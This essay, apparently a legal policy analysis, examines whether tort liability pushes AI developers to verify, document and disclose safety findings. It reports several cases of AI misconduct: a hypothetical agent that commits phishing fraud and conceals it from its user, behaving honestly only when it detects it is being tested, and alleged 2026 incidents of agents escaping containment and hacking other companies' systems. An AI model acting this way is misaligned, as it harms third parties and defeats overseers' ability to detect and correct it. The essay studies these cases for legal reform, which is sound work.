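# Liability as an incentive for AI developers to verify and disclose safety claims

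## What an injured person must prove, and why the developer holds the evidence

Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States it comes mainly from tort law, which state judges have made largely case by case and which lets an injured person sue for money. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI models more or less by default until legislators regulate them properly. A developer knows far more about its model's dangers and its own precautions than the people the model may hurt. Some legal scholars therefore want tort law to change how developers behave as well as compensate the injured. They hope the prospect of paying damages will push developers to find out how safe their models are and disclose what they find.

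The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example in *The Case for AI Liability*. A user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent does this the easiest way, by sending phishing emails, which trick people into handing over personal details, and stealing the identities of those who answer. It also hides what it is doing, so that even a careful user would neither prevent the fraud nor notice it. The victim has lost money, has never dealt with the developer, and has no complaint against the user, who did nothing wrong.

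Agents already do similar things. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued the leading AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. The groups want a court order, not damages, so they don't need to prove what the phishing victim would.

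### The victim's negligence claim

An injured person's most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Its four elements (duty, breach, causation and damage) vary little from state to state.

Her claim may fail on duty before anyone looks at a document. A developer plainly owes strangers reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. But this victim has lost only money, and American courts have long refused, with some narrow exceptions, to recognise a duty to avoid pure economic loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. The lender had no dealings with the accountants, and New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim. Ramakrishnan uses an almost identical example, an agent that commits fraud to keep its user's business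 profitable, and concludes that under orthodox doctrine the developer is in the same position as the accountants. Two years earlier, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) thought it plausible that existing law already made a developer liable when its model hacked into bank accounts to make money for a user. The later article is more reliable because it works through the cases.

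Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by recognising a new duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a human did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The judges stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that the employee was a special risk because of his past behaviour. An agent's past behaviour before release is its behaviour in tests, so if courts follow that reasoning, even whether a duty exists may depend partly on test results that only the developer has seen.

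A victim who gets past this point must then show breach, meaning that the developer fell short of reasonable care. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the company used well-established safety practices, much as a court in a road accident case considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Either way, the victim needs facts from inside the company, such as whether anyone tried the agent on open-ended money-making tasks before release, whether it cheated, and, if a researcher warned about it, who read the warning and why the release went ahead.

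One example is the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. Ramakrishnan reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time to test the model. OpenAI answered that it had tested thoroughly and that the model had passed. Outsiders can hardly tell which account is closer to the truth without OpenAI's records, which a plaintiff gets through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), a guide by lawyers at BakerHostetler, lists what has typically surfaced by the time a judge decides whether to hold a trial: testing data, internal deliberations about design, and early drafts of the safety language.

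Causation is harder because the victim has to prove two links, the first of which is between the agent and her loss. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. The phishing agent also concealed what it had done. The best remaining evidence may be a usage log, which the developer can keep if it runs the model on its own servers. If the developer instead publishes the model for anyone to download, the victim usually has much less evidence.

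The other link is between the breach and the loss. The victim must show that proper testing would have exposed the fraud, and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. The best evidence on the second point is what the company did when earlier tests went badly, which is again in its own files. Weil thinks that victims in her position may be unable to identify any specific precaution that would have prevented their losses. Ramakrishnan is less worried, because courts often require less proof of causation when the proof of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the act caused it. Where courts follow this rule, the developer's test records and internal warnings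 can help prove both breach and causation.

Courts also typically refuse to make a defendant pay for an injury it could not have foreseen. Public warnings from experts help the victim show that the harm was foreseeable, but a memo from the developer's own safety team warning of the same harm would help her more.

Damage is the only element she knows more about than the developer does. She has the bank statements and the ruined credit record. If she also wants punitive damages, which are awarded beyond compensation to punish or deter, she has to show something like reckless indifference to other people's safety, and that again requires evidence of what the company knew.

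Ramakrishnan expects that when a model has behaved outrageously, the plaintiff will still usually be able to find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. But he is concerned that expense and uncertainty reduce the settlement she can hope for and may stop her from suing at all.

### Other standards, and who has to prove what

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused, no matter how careful it was. The victim does not have to prove breach, but must still prove causation and damage. American courts apply one form of strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add to it. Weil proposes that legislatures extend strict liability to cases like the phishing agent, as a Rhode Island bill he helped design would do.

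Product liability, which is liability for harm from a defective product, is only partly strict, although people often call it strict. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers, covers the two main tests for a defective design. Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative. This test is close to negligence, and the victim again needs the developer's engineering records. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users would expect. Few people expect a business assistant to steal identities, so the agent's conduct would be the victim's main evidence of a defect.

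US law has not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot does. A model bill from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify the most advanced AI models as products by statute, on the ground that their developers are best placed to prevent harm. The bill's findings mention the training data, evaluation results and control mechanisms on which a model's safety depends. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that a European Union directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software. American product liability, unlike negligence, covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it excludes an agent that escapes from a developer's own laboratory.

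Whichever standard applies, the outcome may depend on who has to prove what. Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence on a point for the jury or judge to decide it. A plaintiff who fails to meet it loses without the jury considering her claim. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury or judge. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* notes that the standard of proof in civil cases is the preponderance of the evidence. This means more likely than not, so the party who bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The victim normally bears both burdens on the question of breach.

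Ramakrishnan proposes lightening the victim's burden of production and considers shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer. Under the milder proposal, which resembles the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, proof that the agent committed fraud would meet the burden of production. The jury could then find for the victim without further proof of carelessness, but it could also find for the developer. Under the stronger proposal, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it took reasonable care. If the jury thought the developer equally likely to have been careful or careless, the victim would lose under the milder rule but win under the stronger one. A developer with no evidence of its care could stay silent and still hope to win under the milder rule, but would probably lose under the stronger one.

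### Verifying, documenting and disclosing

People who say that liability makes AI developers more transparent or responsible tend to conflate verifying safety claims, documenting the results and disclosing them. Verifying a claim means testing or analysing the model to see whether the claim is true, for instance by giving the agent a thousand simulated businesses to run and counting the frauds. Developers may also use interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Documenting means keeping the results, along with any warnings and the reasons for releasing the model anyway. Disclosing means letting outsiders see these records, though not necessarily the public. A plaintiff's lawyer may read a damning test report in discovery that the public never hears about, since most viable tort claims settle before judgment.

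The same liability rule can encourage testing but discourage record-keeping. A developer that fears a negligence suit has a reason to test its agent, because testing is part of reasonable care. It also has a reason to avoid recording the findings, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues warn, a written record of risks may later help a plaintiff. Strict liability could change these incentives. The developer pays for every fraud its agent commits, so it gains from finding and fixing the flaw, but records of careful work will not win the case, and a plaintiff who need not prove fault has less reason to look for evidence of it. The loss of that information may matter to people outside the lawsuit. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) defends negligence because its lawsuits bring out information about risky companies, which warns third parties and reduces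 demand for those companies' services.

An information-forcing rule makes the better-informed party, here the developer, gain by revealing what it knows or lose by staying silent. Shifting the burden of persuasion is one example. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests another for cases in which logs are missing or incomplete: if the developer controlled the logging, courts should treat poor or selectively kept records as evidence of a defective design, and may shift the burden to whoever was best placed to preserve them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that product liability as a whole has an information-forcing role and is especially well suited to new and uncertain risks.

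The case for liability as a source of trustworthy safety claims therefore depends on three premises, all of which must hold: liability leads developers to investigate risks, developers record what they find, and courts can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. If a developer investigates but writes nothing down, the phishing victim still lacks the evidence she needs. A court that can't judge the quality of a test will favor whoever produces more documentation.

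1. Liability makes developers investigate. Weil defends this, above all for strict liability, which he expects to draw money into testing and interpretability; Ramakrishnan doubts it, because the threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for risks that nobody yet understands.

2. Presumptions and disclosure orders make developers document and reveal. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw from certain facts unless the other side disproves it. The European Commission relied on both devices in its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to the website AI Standard of Care, before withdrawing the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement among member states; Ramakrishnan, though he wants to ease the victim's burden, doubts that any change to liability rules can adequately offset a developer's reasons for keeping bad news to itself.

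3. Courts can tell good safety evidence from bad. Here Ramakrishnan is on the defending side, arguing that judges need not unravel a model's inner workings any more than they need neuroscience to judge a human mistake; the doubters include Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Weil's article answers, who thinks that judges lack the technical expertise.

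## Whether liability makes developers investigate their models

Weil argues for strict liability on the ground that a developer collects the revenue from its model while strangers, such as the phishing victim, bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that negligence liability only partly does this. A developer that has followed the well-established safety practices has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the harm that still happens, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to discover how to prevent that harm. Under strict liability the developer pays for that harm too, so it gains from any new precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

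This matters for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Weil expects developers who must pay for all harm to consider redesigning their systems, testing models more before release, and spending more on interpretability and on alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend. Suppose the phishing agent passes every standard test because it recognises tests and behaves honestly during them. A developer liable only for negligence might then stop investigating. A strictly liable developer still expects to pay for the frauds, so it has a reason to fund interpretability research that might expose the deception.

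Liability gives developers a weaker incentive to do research than to test their models. A company that discovers a better interpretability method often can't stop its rivals from using it, so it pays for all of the research but gets only part of the benefit. Weil accepts that liability doesn't solve this problem, and suggests prizes, subsidies and government funding.

Negligence liability also gives developers some reason to keep up with new safety work. In the RAND primer, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey (2024) warn that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they don't use industry-leading practices, such as rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They advise developers to consider evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use them, and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a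 trained model. They add that safety-minded companies can strengthen everyone's incentives by publicising new procedures and promoting them through industry bodies, since courts may then consider those procedures when they judge other developers. The standard of care can therefore rise over time, but some developer has to adopt each new practice before it becomes an industry custom.

Ramakrishnan has since challenged Weil's account of negligence more directly. He quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil attributes some failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil concludes that developers can't be held negligent for those failures, because no court can name a precaution they should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model was itself a choice, and a jury can find that choice careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest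 court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, similarly said in 1951 that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk.

Courts protect some risky choices from juries. Few judges, for example, would let a jury decide whether a truck driver's scenic route was worth the extra danger to pedestrians. Ramakrishnan argues that social norms permit that sort of driving but don't accept a system's unpredictability as an excuse for releasing it when it could be dangerous. He thinks a developer that made this excuse would invite punitive damages, and he has found no AI developer that has tried it.

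Ramakrishnan seems right about the doctrine, but whether it makes developers investigate their models depends on how likely they think juries are to apply it. Under strict liability, developers could not count on juries declining to apply it. However, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

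### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Either rule is a weaker incentive when a harm would bankrupt the developer. In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The developer can spend $10 million on a basic safety regime that cuts the risk to 1%, $50 million on an advanced one that cuts it to 0.5%, or $200 million on a comprehensive one that cuts it to 0.1%.

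Under strict liability, the developer loses everything it has, $5 billion, if the catastrophe happens. With no safety regime, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, so the developer's expected loss is $100 million. Society would lose $200 billion, which makes its expected loss $4 billion. The table adds the cost of each regime to the remaining expected loss.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk | Developer's total | Society's total |
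|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime. The advanced regime would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million, although it would spare society $1 billion in expected harm. The comprehensive regime would cost $150 million more than the advanced one and reduce the developer's expected liability by only another $20 million, although it would prevent a further $800 million in expected harm.

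Negligence can do better because extra care may let the developer escape liability altogether. Suppose a jury would certainly hold the developer liable if it used the basic regime but would excuse it if it used the advanced one. The advanced regime then costs $50 million with no liability, against a total of $60 million for the basic one, so the developer upgrades. It would also upgrade if the advanced regime gave it only a chance of escaping liability, as long as that chance was above 60%. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's general counsel could tell its leaders that better testing might save the company from ruin. The general counsel could not make that argument under strict liability.

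On his own numbers, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, though he thinks the incentive is significant. Even a developer that takes no precautions and is sure to lose in court has an expected loss of only $100 million, and it won't spend $200 million to avoid that. No liability rule that reaches only the company's assets can make the comprehensive regime worth its cost to the developer.

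Insurance might lead developers to investigate their models. Under strict liability, the comprehensive regime becomes the developer's cheapest option once the losses at stake reach $37.5 billion. This holds whether the developer would pay the losses itself or pay insurance premiums that fall as its risk falls. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) concedes that judgments above a company's value deter nothing, and proposes compulsory liability insurance. He expects insurers to examine developers closely because their own money is at stake, and to charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a financial reason to make their models easier to understand. For catastrophes too large to insure, he would add other measures, including punitive damages after near misses.

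In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurance has already fallen short of similar hopes. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the market grow, because it believed insurers would push companies to improve their security. The market grew, but insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data, not how well it did so. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security had little prospect of a lower premium. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, who have little data on past losses and lack the expertise to assess models.

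Weil cites cyber cover as evidence that insurers can price a new risk before they have a long record of losses. They can, but they can also stay solvent without distinguishing careful customers from careless ones. Many insurers also want to avoid covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A legal mandate would create customers for AI cover, but insurers would still have to learn how to judge a developer's safety work.

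### Reasons not to look

In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer already knows its risk, but a real developer has to investigate, and what it finds may hurt it in court. A test that reveals an agent's frauds lets the developer fix the agent. If the developer releases the agent anyway, or the fix fails, the test result becomes evidence that the developer knew of the danger, and it may help a plaintiff prove causation and win punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test would have no such result to hand over.

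Lawyers know this problem from cases about toxic chemicals, and Ramakrishnan cites two 1997 articles on it. Margaret Berger explained why a corporation might rationally decide that testing and disclosure were against its interests. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* examined the bad incentives created by making victims prove causation. If nobody has studied whether a chemical causes cancer, a cancer patient will struggle to prove that it caused hers.

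A developer that skips tests the whole industry runs takes a different risk, because a jury may consider the omission negligent. Developers are therefore most tempted to avoid unusual investigations that no court would have expected, especially if these might reveal a danger that nobody knows how to fix. Much interpretability research is of this kind, and it is the work that Weil hopes liability will encourage.

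Ramakrishnan finds the problem especially disturbing in AI. Regulators often give car and chemical makers a reason to test their products regardless of how testing affects lawsuits against them, but AI developers have faced much less regulation. Outsiders also rely heavily on developers to understand dangers such as models escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons.

Strict liability would only partly remove a developer's reason to avoid testing its models. The phishing victim could win without showing that the developer knew about the frauds, but her lawyer would still want the test results, because proof of knowledge can bring punitive damages and a larger award for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would be a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

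Strict liability may even make companies more reluctant to produce evidence of causation, because causation is now most of what a plaintiff has to prove. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights or keep the model on its own servers. Publishing the weights leaves the victims of a cyberattack without usage logs, so a strictly liable developer has a reason to choose that more dangerous form of release. A developer has the same incentive under negligence, but must also consider that a jury may find the choice careless.

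### Evidence from cybersecurity

The best evidence on how companies react to these incentives concerns cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others. American courts let companies withhold some communications with their lawyers and some documents they prepare because they expect a lawsuit. So after a breach, companies often have an outside lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators.

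None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. Several had become more cautious after a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One made them doubt they could keep such reports secret. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Lawyers were particularly wary of written recommendations, because if an expert lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff in a later case can point to the other six. Some lawyers were more willing to order a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be documented least.

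The caution affected investigations as well as paperwork. Investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests the lawyers had not requested. Most thought the lack of a report could do a company lasting damage, because its staff could not go back to the findings or use them to argue for a bigger security budget.

The interviewees were less worried about testing before a breach. Lawyers did tone down alarming assessments, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible report in draft. But most interviewees thought the risk of litigation deterring companies from testing was more theoretical than real, because the benefits of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk, though some lawyers disagreed.

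This evidence moderately supports the claim that liability makes developers investigate, but it may not carry over to AI. An attack directly harms a company with weak security, so the company has a reason to test even if nobody sues, but a developer whose agent defrauds a stranger may lose very little unless somebody traces the fraud. Interviews also can't establish how common a practice is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge.

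Schwarcz and Wolff apply these lessons to AI in a 2026 *Fordham Law Review* article, which they summarise in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They fear that insurers will respond to greater liability by bringing in lawyers and requiring symbolic safeguards, which would protect AI companies from lawsuits without making their systems much safer. Calo is more hopeful because he thinks negligence law has pushed companies towards stronger testing in computer security and can do the same for AI. Both views could be right if liability leads companies to test more but keep fewer written records.

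### Penalties, immunity and audits

Ramakrishnan lists several statutes that might improve the incentives. A developer that lost a tort case would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent, independent experts to look regularly for such risks. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could owe compensation personally, which would matter most if the company was insolvent. He also suggests penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that at least one comparable company used, which would let a single company raise the standard for everyone.

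All of these penalties depend on someone tracing the harm to the developer. A company that expects to escape notice has little reason to fear extra damages, and investigating its models might make the company easier to catch. The penalty for failing to hire auditors is the most promising, because a court can easily check whether a company hired any, though it is harder to establish whether they are any good. Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own auditors will look for lenient ones, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent testing groups employ former staff of the leading AI companies and need those companies' permission to test their models.

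Legislators could reward disclosure instead. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over the use of AI by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published technical documentation about their models. This would encourage companies to reveal what they know, but it would do less to encourage them to learn more, since a developer that knows of few failures in its models has few to publish. Weil makes a related criticism of SB 813, a failed California bill that would have protected developers that met a private body's standards. He argues that developers would have done only what was necessary to earn the protection.

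Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose a narrower protection for companies that investigate cyberattacks. A company could keep its investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer ran it, but would have to disclose specific technical evidence about the breach. Investigators could then write frank recommendations without helping a plaintiff, and the company would still be liable for its carelessness. A similar rule for AI incidents looks better than immunity from suit, because developers would have one less reason to avoid writing reports and would still have a reason to prevent harm.

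State legislatures have begun to require disclosure directly. California's SB 53 makes large AI companies report on their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff support the law, although it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer would save 40 times that maximum by choosing the basic safety regime over the advanced one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

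A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so a reporting duty alone does not remove the temptation to avoid looking. The Illinois law is the most direct remedy of the three because auditors are hired to look, provided that they are independent and competent.

### The incident disclosures of 2026

The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among the organisations that had announced serious failures to contain AI agents by late August 2026. OpenAI's case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

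These announcements show that developers sometimes investigate and disclose failures despite the threat of lawsuits, but not that the threat made them do so. California's reporting law was already in force, companies may hope to protect their reputations by speaking first, and Hugging Face could have announced the attack itself. Disclosure can also bring legal trouble. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

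Delays are just as hard to interpret. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Fear of litigation could explain such a delay, but so could slow detection or a long internal investigation. Nobody knows how many incidents developers missed or kept secret. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the public sees a small and unrepresentative set of AI harms, mainly those that companies can't hide. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare auditors' findings with developers' announcements before and after a change in liability law.

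In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because knowledge of AI safety was at an early stage and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that those capabilities were emerging while knowledge of safety remained immature. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give officials or independent firms the power to check that work before anyone is hurt. Weil still puts liability first, but his insurance plan would also have outsiders examine developers in advance, and he would keep public oversight for extreme risks that premiums don't reflect.

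## How presumptions and disclosure orders reward good records

A developer that has tested its model still has to decide what to record. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must prove breach, so missing records usually help the developer. Courts and legislators have four main ways to make missing records count against the developer instead.

The mildest is a permissive inference, which lets the jury find carelessness from the agent's fraud alone but doesn't require it to.

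A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the jury must accept the presumed fact if the developer offers no evidence against it. The amount of evidence the developer needs varies, but US federal courts normally require only some, and the victim must then persuade the jury.

If the burden of persuasion is reversed, the developer has to convince the jury that it took reasonable care, and offering some contrary evidence is not enough.

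Courts can also make an adverse finding against a party that withholds or destroys evidence. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a US federal judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, or enter judgment against the company. This can be the harshest of the four devices, but it is also the narrowest, because it punishes a developer for hiding a report but not for failing to write one. The lawyers in Schwarcz and colleagues' cybersecurity study who told investigators not to write final reports therefore faced little risk of this penalty.

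### What a record is worth

Whether records help a careful developer in court can depend on who bears the burden of persuasion. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a developer faces a $10 million claim. When the plaintiff bears the burden, as is usual, the developer wins 80% of the time without records and 70% with them, because even a good safety team writes worried emails and recommends precautions that the company rejects. When the developer bears the burden, it wins only 20% of the time without records but still wins 70% with them.

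| Burden of persuasion | Expected payment without records | Expected payment with records | Effect of keeping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the victim | $2 million | $3 million | Costs $1 million |
| On the developer | $8 million | $3 million | Saves $5 million |

Keeping records becomes worthwhile once a developer without them wins less than 70% of the time. A permissive inference might therefore be enough incentive, if juries drew it often.

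Records of carelessness hurt a developer's case under either rule. Suppose they cut a careless developer's chance of winning to 10%, so it expects to pay $9 million. Having no records would then save it $7 million under the ordinary burden, but only $1 million under the reversed one.

A developer often has to choose its record-keeping policy before it knows what the records will show. On these figures, a developer that bears the burden of persuasion should keep records if the chance that they will show care seems greater than one in six, while a developer facing the ordinary burden should never keep them. The real numbers could be very different.

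### Res ipsa loquitur and malfunctioning models

Courts already infer carelessness from some accidents under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He couldn't show what anyone had done wrong, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody was careless.

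The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises the common law in Restatements, which courts often follow. Ramakrishnan associates its second Restatement of tort law (1965) with the traditional test, which requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that injured the plaintiff. The 1965 text is somewhat looser, treating exclusive control as only one way of ruling out other culprits. Under the third Restatement (2010), the question is whether accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant.

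The requirement of exclusive control suits a barrel in a warehouse better than an AI model. The phishing agent's user chose its task, another company may have fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose), and a cloud provider may have run it. If the developer published the weights, it had no control over the agent when the fraud took place, although publishing them may have been careless. If it ran the agent on its own servers, it had far more control, but that doesn't show its testing was poor. Ramakrishnan prefers the 2010 version, but thinks trial courts need more specific guidance on which kinds of model behaviour count.

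Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, had already defended the doctrine for robot accidents. He discusses a collision in San Francisco in December 2017, when a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes, turned back, and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that modern robots log accidents in such detail that a court can infer who was at fault, so victims like Nilsson don't have to find a fault in millions of lines of code, which many scholars doubted they could do.

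This argument applies only partly to AI agents. A jury can compare a log of the Cruise car's movements with ordinary good driving. The phishing agent's log might show the fraud just as clearly, but the victim's claim is about what the developer did earlier, when it tested and released the agent. She needs a rule that lets the jury infer how the developer acted from how the agent acted.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine that would lighten the victim's burden of production. A victim who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could reach the jury without expert testimony. Many states already have a similar product liability rule that lets an obvious malfunction serve as circumstantial evidence of a defect. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers conduct that would be seriously unlawful and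 injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The other covers conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties.

The phishing agent fits both definitions. The victim could reach the jury by proving the emails and the identity theft, but she would still need a court to recognise a duty to protect her from financial loss, and she would have to link this agent to her loss. The developer could respond with its records, such as a report showing that the agent committed no fraud in a thousand simulated businesses. Without such records, it could offer little more than a general assurance that it had been careful.

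The rule would also help a victim who can't find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies may still own shares in them, and that academics have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

He defends the inference by arguing that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This is convincing for an agent that often commits fraud, but less so for one that does it once in ten million tasks. Good testing could easily miss such a rare failure, and a popular model would still injure many people. A permissive inference lets the jury consider whether good testing missed the failure, while a reversed burden would make the developer prove that it did.

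Like strict liability, the rule would give victims less reason to expose carelessness, but Ramakrishnan expects them to keep looking for it because proving it can increase their damages. He notes that many other complaints against OpenAI make allegations like those in the Raine case, and he thinks it may be wrong to make someone with a strong claim bear extra costs so that the public can learn more.

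### Rhode Island's alternative to breach

Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, would not require the victim to prove that the developer breached a duty of care. Under its House companion, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), she would instead have to prove that the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. She would also have to prove that this conduct caused her injury, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been.

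Fraud requires an intention to deceive. The bill does not let a developer use the defence that software has no intentions. If a person who acted as the agent did would have had the relevant state of mind, the court must presume that the agent had it too. The developer may try to disprove this but bears the burden of persuasion.

The developer would have two other defences. It could prove that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. It could also prove that the model performed worse than the user intended or expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. Neither defence would help the phishing agent's developer, because identity theft would breach that standard of care and be wrongful in a human.

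The bill covers only the largest models, broadly those that cost more than $100 million to train, and it protects only people who were not using the model. It also requires an injury that would count as "actual harm" in an ordinary negligence claim, so a developer could still argue that lost money alone doesn't qualify.

Like other forms of strict liability, this would do little to reward a developer for keeping records of its own care. Logs of what the model did would be much more valuable, because the court would decide the case by comparing the model's conduct with a competent human's.

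The bill has stalled. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), is a Senate committee's recommendation on 18 March 2025 to hold it for further study. In February 2026, four representatives introduced a similar House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The House bill has no size threshold, covers users as well as other people, and does not require "actual harm". Its defences are also broader, because a developer that proved one would escape liability under existing law too. A developer could then release a model carelessly and still defeat a negligence claim by showing that the model had behaved as well as a careful human.

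### The European Union's two directives

Litigants in many European countries have much less access to each other's files than American litigants get through discovery. In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Liability Directive and a revision of the EU's rules on defective products. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their own legislation.

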